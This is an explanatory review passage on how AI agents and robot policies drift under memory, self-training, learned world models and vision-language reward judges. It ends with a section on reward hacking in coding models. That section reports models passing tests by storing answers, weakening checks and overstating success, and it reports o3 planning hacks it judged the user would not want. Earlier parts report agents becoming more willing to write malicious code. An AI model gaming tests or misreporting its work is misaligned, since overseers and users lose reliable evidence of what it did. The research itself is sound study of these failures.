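An agent can also become less safe without any change to its parameters. Many agents keep notes on past tasks and add the relevant ones to the prompt for each new task. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model work through three rounds of software repairs and write down the strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it had these notes and 54.4% with them.

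The share of requests for which the agent produced harmful code rose by less than refusals fell, from 0.6% to 20.6%. On the remaining quarter of requests, it neither refused nor succeeded. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how much usable malware the agent wrote, though it did become much more willing to try. Telling the agent to treat its notes only as references brought refusals back up to 66.9%.

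In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories collected only from harmless tasks on websites or in simulated households. All seven then carried out harmful instructions more often. With GPT-4o on one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 51%. Memories also make the prompt longer, which can itself change how a model behaves. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of equal length, and the rate was 38%.

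Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the content of the memories, which describe how to proceed with a task but not when to stop. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agent less safe. When the agent could also remember its own refusals, it carried out fewer harmful instructions but refused more harmless ones.

They also read the cases that had switched from safe to unsafe. In the household tasks, between 18% and 39% of the switches, depending on the model, happened because the memory restored a correct output format, which let the agent issue a valid command where it had previously failed to. As with OpenVLA-OFT, the agent had sometimes been safe earlier only because it was unable to carry out the task.

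Memory of past feedback can also lead an agent to repeat actions that scored well even when they do harm. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had earned. Leading models of 2025 chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. They never did so without the records. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers designed the cases to elicit such choices, so the percentage does not measure how often they would occur in ordinary use.

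A separate simulation showed that safety can start to decline suddenly. A customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because the agent had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The feedback came from outside the agent, which is necessary for correcting self-reinforcing error, but it measured the customer's satisfaction rather than whether the refund was right.

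Changing how an agent combines its answers can also reduce refusals. Shao and colleagues let a search procedure redesign a coding system to score higher on ordinary programming problems. The winning design wrote three answers and picked one. Its refusal rate for malicious requests was 5.6%, down from 36.3% before the redesign, although the underlying model did not change. The selection step tended to favour more detailed answers, and refusals contain little detail. If the three answers were independent and any attempt at the task beat a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three answers were refusals, which would happen about 5% of the time (0.363³). Real answers to the same request are not independent, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how much a selection rule can reduce refusals without any change to the model.

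The results on tools are harder to interpret as drift because the tests didn't compare agents with earlier versions of themselves. Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier setting acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. When Shao and colleagues offered agents software projects with hidden malicious code, the most careful model refused only 7.3%. The agents showed poor security judgement, but it may have been there from the start.

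### Whether the source of the reward matters

The published results do not show that models rewarded by environment feedback keep more of their safety behaviour than models that reward themselves, as they should if environment feedback prevented value drift.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five small chat models on competition mathematics, using each model's own majority votes as the reward, with no outside check. They tested each model before and after training on three collections of jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The share of harmful answers was largely unchanged. In 14 of the 15 comparisons it changed by six percentage points or less, and it never rose by more than two. In the other comparison it fell from 35% to 5%.

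Cho and colleagues studied rewards that came from a check. Across six models trained by reinforcement learning on maths or code, the share of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points on average. In two models trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, it rose by about 25 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that checked rewards avoid the usual trade-off between skill and safety.

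The average combines increases and decreases in harmful answers. On the largest test, with 1,000 harmful requests, a 32-billion-parameter chat model gave harmful answers to 9.9% before reinforcement learning and 15.7% after it. A mathematics model that started at 62.6% fell to 52.6% in one version of the training and 38% in another, which pulled the average down. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter chat model raised its rate to 27.5% in one case and 50.3% in the other. Reinforcement learning did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but the training data also differed. The way a model learns may affect safety more here than the source of its reward.

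Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of reward sources. They applied two self-training methods, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL (which trains on mathematical reasoning), to the same three chat models and measured refusals on the same requests. Refusals fell to 70–75% under both, so Absolute Zero's code checks gave no visible protection. But the study was designed to test a way to preserve safety, and the two methods also differ in subject and in how they generate problems.

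No published study appears to compare text-only and environment-based self-training on the same tests of values. Such a study would have to start both from the same safety-trained model, use the same problems and number of updates, and vary only whether the reward comes from a vote or an outside check. It would also need to test honesty and risky choices, since nearly all the experiments so far have counted refusals or harmful actions.

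## Training inside learned world models

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and a physical robot makes them slowly, partly because somebody usually has to put the objects back after each one. Developers therefore train robots in a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what the cameras will show after an action. The rewards then come from predicted outcomes, so they can count as outside feedback only to the extent that the predictions match the world.

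### From recordings to imagined practice

A recording of a robot at work is a sequence of observations o and actions a. To fit a world model, a developer adjusts its parameters until the recorded observations become as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of

−log p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

over all the recorded steps, or a close equivalent for video. Nobody has to label anything, because the recording already contains the right answer to every prediction.

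The policy can then practise without the robot. It receives a real starting image and proposes a few movements. The world model generates the images that would follow, and the policy uses them to choose its next movements. A separate reward model uses the generated images to estimate whether the task succeeded, which can introduce further errors. The training code makes successful behaviour more likely. The robot then tries out the updated policy, and the next round of world-model training includes the new recordings.

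The system collects real experience, fits a world model to it, uses the model to generate imagined experience, updates its policy, and then acts in the real world to collect more data. *Physical AI* (2026) traces this alternation between real and imagined experience to work by Sutton in 1991. In a recent version, *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 real attempts per type of task in each round and generated 500 imagined ones. Many other systems fit the world model once and collect no more data from the robot, which saves effort but means the model's predictions are not corrected further.

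### How small errors add up

Suppose a world model has a 1% chance of a wrong prediction at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so 63% of 100-step rollouts contain at least one error. For 10-step rollouts, the figure is just under 10%.

A world model's prediction errors depend on its earlier errors, because it predicts each new image from images it has already generated. If it predicts that a cup slides two centimetres too far, every later prediction starts from the wrong position. Model collapse also comes from feeding a model's output back in as input, but it happens through retraining, whereas these errors carry forward within a single rollout.

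In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this growth on a robot that plays a tabletop version of curling. They fed the recorded movements from 64 real episodes into a world model and compared its images with the real ones. The average difference per pixel rose from 12.5 in the first quarter of an episode to 23.7 in the last. In one episode, the real stone came to rest at the centre of the target, but the world model showed it at the edge, which changes the score.

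Developers can limit the build-up by keeping rollouts short and starting them from real recordings. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists short-horizon prediction, uncertainty estimates and continued contact with real experience among the practical requirements for robots.

### Why training finds the errors that pay

Training makes a behaviour more likely whenever the world model predicts it will succeed, even if the prediction is wrong. It therefore favours errors that make a policy look better than it is. Without this effect, random errors in both directions would partly cancel over many rollouts.

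Suppose a robot has two ways to lift a cup. In 99% of attempts it grips the handle, which works half the time, both in reality and in the world model. In the other 1% it pinches the rim, which never works in reality. The recordings contain so few pinches that the world model wrongly shows every pinch succeeding. With β at 0.2, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of a pinch by e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12, in every round of training.

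| Rounds of training | Attempts that pinch the rim | Success in the world model | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 11% | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 3% |

Before training, the world model misjudged only one attempt in 100, so a test on ordinary recordings would have made it look excellent.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models* revived the idea of a world model in reinforcement learning, according to a 2026 survey of the same name by Zidan, Pan and colleagues. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of a game based on Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives. The agent discovered a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing and sometimes made fireballs vanish as they formed. It survived for about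 2,090 steps in the imitation but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random.

Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imitation's predictions more random, so that the trick no longer worked reliably. At the best setting, the agent scored lower in the imitation, about 920 steps, but survived about 1,090 steps in the real game.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the underlying weakness is almost unavoidable. The paper calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the opposite order from reality:

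J_model(π) > J_model(π′), but J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected total reward. When policies can vary continuously, any world model that affects their ranking either ranks them all in the same order as the real environment does or is exploitable. The theorem does not establish how much reward is lost when the model reverses the order of two policies, or whether training will find such a reversal. The paper also gives a looser definition of exploitability and derives a planning horizon short enough to rule it out.

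### Imagined grasps and fresh recordings

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "hallucination" for an imagined outcome that does not match the real one. In its opening example, the world model shows a robot arm grasping an object, but the grasp fails in reality.

The method has three defences. One is a more stable world model, which makes every prediction from the first image of the episode and the latest four. The fixed first image keeps objects and background from gradually changing.

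Another approach is to start some imagined rollouts near critical moments. Whether a robot picks up an object may depend on a brief contact late in the attempt, and a rollout from the beginning will have accumulated errors by then. Jiang and colleagues therefore started some rollouts from recorded images taken shortly before the point where the original policy usually failed. In one of their examples, a rollout from the beginning wrongly showed success, while one started near the critical moment correctly showed the failure.

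Jiang and colleagues first fitted the world model to 1,500 trajectories, or recorded attempts, from the original policy. After a period of imagined training had changed the policy, they recorded 1,000 trajectories from the new version and used them to refine the world model.

The main tests used LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, in place of the real world. The tasks were divided into four sets of ten. The policy began with one demonstration per task, and each method could use 2,500 LIBERO trajectories per set.

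| Training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40.5% |
| Direct reinforcement learning in LIBERO | 44.6% |
| WMPO, an earlier world-model method | 50.9% |
| WoVR | 69.5% |

Direct training made little progress because 2,500 attempts are few for this kind of reinforcement learning, but a world model can generate any number of imagined attempts from them. The quality of the world model mattered most on the longest tasks, where WMPO brought no gain and WoVR raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%. The differences were smaller when the policy started from a full set of demonstrations. Success rose from 88.1% to 92.4% with WMPO and 96.0% with WoVR.

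Another comparison, on two of the four sets of tasks, isolates the value of fresh data. With a world model based on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy, average success was 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more trajectories from that same policy raised it to 77.5%. When the extra 1,000 came from the changed policy instead, it reached 82.5%. The same quantity of data was therefore worth 1.7 percentage points from the old policy and 6.7 from the new one. (Starting every rollout at the beginning of the episode lowered the final figure to 79.7%.)

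The training curves are consistent with this explanation. Before the refit, success in imagination could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged. Afterwards, the two agreed more closely. In the cup example, recordings from the changed policy would include many failed pinches, so the next fit would remove the error that training had exploited.

Guo and colleagues measured this kind of correction on a physical robot arm. They first trained a world model on expert demonstrations, which contain few failures, and it showed success in 11 of 20 interactions that had really failed. After they added the robot's own attempts to the training data, that number fell to 1 of 20. But the corrected model also showed failure in 4 of 30 interactions that had really succeeded, up from 2.

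WoVR also improved policies on physical robots, from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one. But Jiang and colleagues skipped the refit in these runs to save effort, and instead varied the data by recording attempts from several stages of the policy's initial training. The physical results therefore support training in a world model, but they are not evidence for refitting it.

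### Discounting errors or correcting them

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, kept the world model fixed and tried to make its errors less profitable. They trained a second network to score each generated clip from 0 for reliable to 1 for hallucinated, based on how far generated clips had differed from recordings of the same movements. The score then reduces the reward:

R′ = (1 − αH) · R

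Here R is the original reward, H is the hallucination score, and α sets the strength of the discount.

People labelled 50 clips to test the network. It scored a random hallucinated clip higher than a random one without hallucinations about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality identified the hallucinated clip only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture did not indicate a correct prediction.

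On three sets of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, while a version of WoVR without the refit reached 60.9%. On a physical robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and WoVR in 29, a difference that chance could easily produce. Since Chen and colleagues left out the refit, their comparison does not show whether discounting errors works better than collecting fresh data, and a developer could do both.

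With α at 0.3, the main setting in the experiments, a success that the network scores as completely hallucinated still earns 70% of its reward. That is less than a reliable success earns but more than a failure earns, so if nothing the robot tries really works, training will still favour the hallucination. A stronger discount reduces this risk but also discards useful practice. On one set of tasks, success was 61.6% with α at 0.3 and 66.2% with α at 1. Even the best discount does not show the policy what would really have happened.

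Luo and colleagues kept correcting the world model throughout policy training, using real attempts by one physical robot. The robot practised for about eight hours while 40 graphics processors ran imagined rollouts. The method also returns to an earlier moment in an attempt and tries a different movement from exactly the same situation, which no physical robot can do.

To test the updates, Luo and colleagues repeated the training with a world model that stayed frozen after its first fit. They then ran both policies on the physical robot.

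| Task | Frozen world model | Updated world model | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a ball into a bucket | 26.7% | 40.0% | 90 |
| Tabletop curling against a person | 52.6% | 64.4% | 135 |
| Removing blocks from a tower | 64.7% | 69.3% | 150 |

Before this training, the robot had succeeded in 25.6% of its tosses and 51.1% of its curling games, so practice in the frozen world model barely helped with either task. When the world model was updated, the robot beat the average of three human players at both. Chance could easily explain the difference on the block task and could barely explain the other two, but the robot did better with the updated model on all three tasks.

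### What fresh recordings can correct

Fresh recordings of a robot running its current policy can help correct a world model's predictions, because they show what actually followed the robot's movements and do not contain the model's errors. Developers must still refit the model often enough to keep up with the policy, since each policy change can lead the robot into situations that earlier recordings did not cover.

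Fitting a world model to recordings does not correct a mistaken goal, because the reward plays no part in the fitting. A proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* amounts to the following case. A designer wants a machine to press the right-hand button, but the reward counts presses of the left-hand one. A policy that always presses left earns the most reward under every possible world model, so better prediction cannot change which policy scores highest.

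A more accurate simulator can make a mistaken goal more harmful. Suppose a robot earns a reward for an empty table, and the quickest way to empty it is to sweep the dishes onto the floor. If a crude world model wrongly predicts that the sweep will fail, training will discourage it. Once recordings of a few accidental sweeps have corrected the prediction, training will favour the sweep and make it more reliable. No published experiment appears to have trained policies on a wrong reward in simulators of increasing accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

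An accurate simulator can also help people notice the mistake, because it shows the broken dishes before the robot moves. But someone has to look at the prediction and object to it, and their response depends on what they are asked. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which one imagined route takes seven steps and another takes three by passing through a wall. A person asked to choose the better solution may pick the shortcut, and training on that choice would reinforce the simulator's error. The same person would reject the shortcut if asked which route is more realistic.

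Their method uses judgements of realism to repair the world model itself. In tests with computer-generated judgements, a basic version needed about a million comparisons to match a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. Concentrating the comparisons where the model was least certain made them more useful. In one set of mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the accuracy of an already trained model from 88% to 97%. Judgements of realism cannot correct the robot's goal, though, because a realistic video can still show a bad outcome, such as dishes smashing on the floor.

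## Robot rewards judged from camera images

When a robot practises in the real world, its camera shows what actually happened, so the images contain none of a world model's prediction errors. But the camera does not supply the reward that training also needs, so something else has to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

Rewards are easy to compute in a simulator, because it stores the position of every object and the training code can look up how far a drawer has moved. With a physical drawer, the code can't do this unless someone has fitted a sensor. Lee and colleagues explain that developers have therefore relied either on people, who must score every attempt, or on hand-written rules, which break easily and take a lot of trial and error to tune. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) mentions a rule that detects whether an object is in place by tracking coloured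 pixels in part of the camera image.

Developers increasingly use a trained judge to score a robot's attempts. The judge is usually a vision-language model that receives the instruction and images of the attempt. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) counts 114 methods of this general kind. The reward depends on how the judge interprets the images, so if it consistently misinterprets a certain kind of scene, collecting more real images of that scene will not correct the reward.

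### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a published judge model that received the instruction and eight images of each attempt and returned the probability that the attempt had succeeded. The simulator also recorded the drawers' actual movements, which Robometer did not receive. An attempt was a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It was a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer fell short of that and the upper drawer had opened more than 20 mm further.

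After learning from demonstrations, the controller opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. In the rest, it mostly made little progress. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on 5,040 attempts per run. The reward was Robometer's score, the score from Lee and colleagues' judge RoboReward-8B, or the actual distance the middle drawer had opened.

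| Reward | Change in correct openings | Change in wrong-drawer openings |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The 1.6-point rise is within the margin of error, while each of the five Robometer runs clearly increased how often the arm opened both the right drawer and the wrong one. Robometer's rewards taught the arm to open drawers, but not which one to open. Among attempts that opened a drawer, the share that opened the right one was 55% before training, 52% after training with Robometer, and 66% after training on true completion.

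Luo and colleagues then ran the controllers on a physical Franka arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. In 120 trials per condition, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before reinforcement learning, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. Correct openings rose from 10.8% before reinforcement learning to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion.

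All the training took place in simulation, so the physical trials show that the behaviour carries over to a real robot but don't test whether training on real images would produce it. However, Robometer made the same mistake on real images. On videos of the untrained controller's physical trials, it gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 across all attempts.

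### Why the usual checks missed it

Before trusting a judge, a developer would normally check that it can tell successes from failures, and then that the robot succeeds more often as training proceeds. Robometer passed both checks. The judge scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the robot's success rate rose by 10 points.

That figure combines two very different ones. Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 53.9% of the time, but above any other failure 91.4% of the time. The overall figure is an average of these, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures in the 512 attempts, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 did not:

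(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Wrong-drawer attempts made up only 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall score. A judge that scored every wrong-drawer attempt above every success would still have reached 0.76.

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues gave Robometer the same images with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell to nearly zero. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). The scores therefore depended on the kind of task but did not correctly reflect which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B had the same fault.

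### When a wrong outcome becomes more common

The reweighting formula explains why both kinds of opening increased. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, its factor e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, where r is an attempt's score. The new share of an outcome is then approximately

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (outcome's average score − overall average score)/β)

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if it scores lower than success. Robometer's scores for the initial attempts averaged 0.32 because most attempts achieved little. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, far above the overall average and slightly below the 0.64 for successes.

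A simplified calculation shows the effect at β = 0.5, if every attempt receives the average score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both become more common, while other failures become rarer. Luo and colleagues' full calculation, using the individual scores, gave increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures. Over eight training runs, the real increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only redistribute probability among things the controller already did, whereas real training also produces new behaviour.

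Stronger training can make the problem easier to notice. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues kept a controller fixed and trained only the selection of random noise from 24 preset patterns, which vary the controller's movements. Training settled on the patterns with the highest scores. In one run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, so a developer watching the success rate would have noticed a problem. Gentler training makes the problem harder to notice but does not prevent it. With Robometer as the reward, wrong-drawer openings increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point.

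### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance on another task. A simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The controller mostly chose a cube by its position, so it stacked the decoy instead of the right cube. Decoy stacks therefore had to be compared with successful stacks rather than with the average of all attempts.

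Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the stacked cube had started in one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. With a similar, slightly less red decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in this arrangement. They predicted no increase when the two cubes swapped places, or in a third arrangement that also used blue decoys.

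All three predictions were right, and the same judge produced a good or bad policy depending on where the cubes stood. In the first arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero, and the arm ended up stacking the correct cube in 88% and 84% of attempts.

A developer can use this as a check before training by running the starting policy, labeling what it did, and comparing the judge's average scores. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It correctly predicted the result in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions beforehand. It can only detect failures that the starting policy already produces and that somebody has thought to label.

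### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by changing the images and leaving Robometer as it was. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final scene, returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place, and rendered new images for Robometer to score. An open upper drawer appeared in its starting position, so opening it no longer looked like progress. The average score of wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

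Training on these scores raised correct openings by 14.1 points and left wrong-drawer openings roughly unchanged (+1.9 points). On the physical arm, the resulting controllers opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the arm no longer stacked the decoy, and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

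This repair needs a copy of the scene that software can rearrange, so it does not work for training on a physical robot. As an alternative, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Training on the classifier's scores, from a different starting controller, raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings. On a physical robot, people would have to supply the labels.

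### How often judges are wrong

Other studies from 2026 found that many judges make mistakes. Lee and colleagues asked 22 models to score robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. RoboReward-8B, which the researchers had trained for this task, had the smallest average error, 0.67 points.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested judges on other people's videos, and its results were less favourable to specialised judges. It collected 2,197 attempts from 14 sources and tested how well 13 models could tell whether each had succeeded. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, while the specialised RoboReward-8B scored only 0.62. The judges did well when they could tell the outcome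 from which object had moved. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts are touching. When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to assume success. Cropping the images to the part that showed the outcome improved the best model's score by about two percentage points.

The wording of an instruction can also change the reward. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed judges the same video with several paraphrases of the same instruction and measured the share of videos that received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5). For GPT-5.1, the share was 15% when the paraphrases only swapped in synonyms, and 30% when they turned a description of an action into a description of the desired result, or the reverse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share was 61% with this second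 kind of paraphrase. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more consistent.

The RoboReward models stayed below 12%, but the videos came from their developers' own benchmark, which may have favoured them. Jeung and colleagues also trained a small model on correct scores, with a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. The share of videos to which it gave contradictory scores fell from 20% to about 6%.

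Newer general models still have some of these weaknesses. Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, picked the most complete of several attempts at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. They were much worse at following an attempt as it unfolded. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images, it detected 36% of the moments when the robot lost progress, and about two thirds of the setbacks it reported had not happened.

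Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to detect, because a judge that does not check the destination counts it as progress. None of the judges could report that the camera view was insufficient. Most of the judges that compared pairs of images reported progress even when the view showed nothing of the task.

### What better judges improve

Lee and colleagues tested whether a more accurate judge produces a better robot. They repeated the experiment in which a person scored a physical arm's attempts to open a drawer, but used models as the judges. They also added a task in which the arm had to move a toy monkey onto a towel.

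| Source of the reward | Drawer opened | Toy moved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 45% | 10% |
| RoboReward-8B | 80% | 50% |
| Person | 90% | 75% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the order is the same on both tasks, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was also the less accurate of the two models on Lee and colleagues' benchmark. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a judge's accuracy and the success of the robot it trained. The wrong-drawer result is consistent with this, since success rose there too, but neither a judge's accuracy nor the robot's success rate shows which failures the judge rewards.

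Much of RoboReward's accuracy came from examples of failure. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not followed. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

Gumbsch and colleagues improved a judge model by changing its instruction instead of retraining it. In a simulated nut-fitting task, the judge's rewards had risen throughout training although the robot never succeeded. In a simulated can-moving task, the judge had classed 26.1% of clips showing the unfinished task as successes. The researchers had a second model repeatedly rewrite the instruction and kept the versions that led to fewer mistakes on three demonstrations. False successes on the can clips fell to zero, but the share of real successes the judge correctly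 identified also fell, from 100% to 68.8%.

The researchers accepted that the judge would miss some successes, because a missed success only slows learning, whereas a falsely reported one reinforces the wrong behaviour. Some of the rewritten instructions were inaccurate. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because that fitted the judge's interpretation of the images better. Even so, a physical robot trained with this method to put a lid on a pot succeeded about as often as one trained with a hand-defined success criterion.

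Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, compared judges in a harder setting, where robots began with random movements and learned only from the judge's scores. They plotted each judge's estimate of progress against the robot's actual progress. With GPT-5 or Gemini as the judge, failed training usually ended in reward hacking, where the robot got high scores despite making little progress. Their own judge, SOLE-R1, more often gave failing robots low or noisy scores, which taught them little but did not reward failure. With SOLE-R1, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

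SOLE-R1's training data included attempts that went off course. When Schroeder and colleagues instead trained a version on expert videos and simple reversals of them, reward hacking increased substantially because the judge gave high scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal. They warn that robots can still exploit the full version's errors in unfamiliar situations.

These experiments measured whether robots completed their tasks, not how safely. Liang and colleagues cite a real-robot study by Tian and colleagues in which learned judges over-rewarded unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected. As with the wrong drawer, training would make such behaviour more common whenever it scored higher than the attempts it could replace, even if safe successes scored higher still.

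## Reward hacking in software environments and its spread to other behaviour

Software is the clearest test of environment feedback because a program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas a judge that rewards a robot based on camera images must first interpret them. But the reward for passing tests is only a proxy for working code, and models have learned to pass tests without writing code that works.

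### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose a model has to write a program that converts the numbers from 1 to 3,999 into Roman numerals, and ten known tests check the result. A program that only stores the ten expected answers passes every test. It works for just 10 of the 3,999 numbers but earns the same reward as a program that works for all of them.

The reweighting formula shows when training will favour this shortcut. Suppose 2% of the model's attempts store the answers and the rest are honest. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and β is 0.2.

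| Honest attempts that pass | Attempts that cheat before training | Attempts that cheat after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 2% | 55% |
| 0% | 2% | 75% |

Cheating becomes more common during training only by replacing honest failures, because an honest success earns the same reward. It therefore barely spreads on easy problems but becomes the main behaviour on problems the model can hardly ever solve, including ones that nobody could solve honestly because the tests contain mistakes.

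*Specification gaming*, an older name for much the same thing, goes back to simple game-playing agents that found loopholes by accident. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the problem is now different in kind because large models can reason about how they are evaluated.

### How common it is

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published an early count of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It found that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on a smaller set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually hacked in every run of one of them. METR suggests that the rate was higher partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder.

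o3 planned these hacks even though it could tell that the user would not want them. After it had planned one, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tested different instructions in the prompt for one task, running each version 20 times. The model planned to hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences between these figures could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people it had paid to attempt its tasks, although they earned more for better scores.

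By June 2026, cheating was frequent enough to prevent a reliable estimate of one model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. It estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure a robust measure of what the model could do.

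*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects further cases. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair real programs, and the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The research group Transluce found that models also frequently overstated success and weakened checks in users' real coding sessions, and it classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

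These percentages cannot be combined into a general rate because each comes from different tasks and uses a different definition of cheating. Some of the tasks drew attention because models cheated on them. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. In two comparisons they generally did, each with an exception for one company's models, while a third found the opposite.

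### Reinforcement learning and hard tasks

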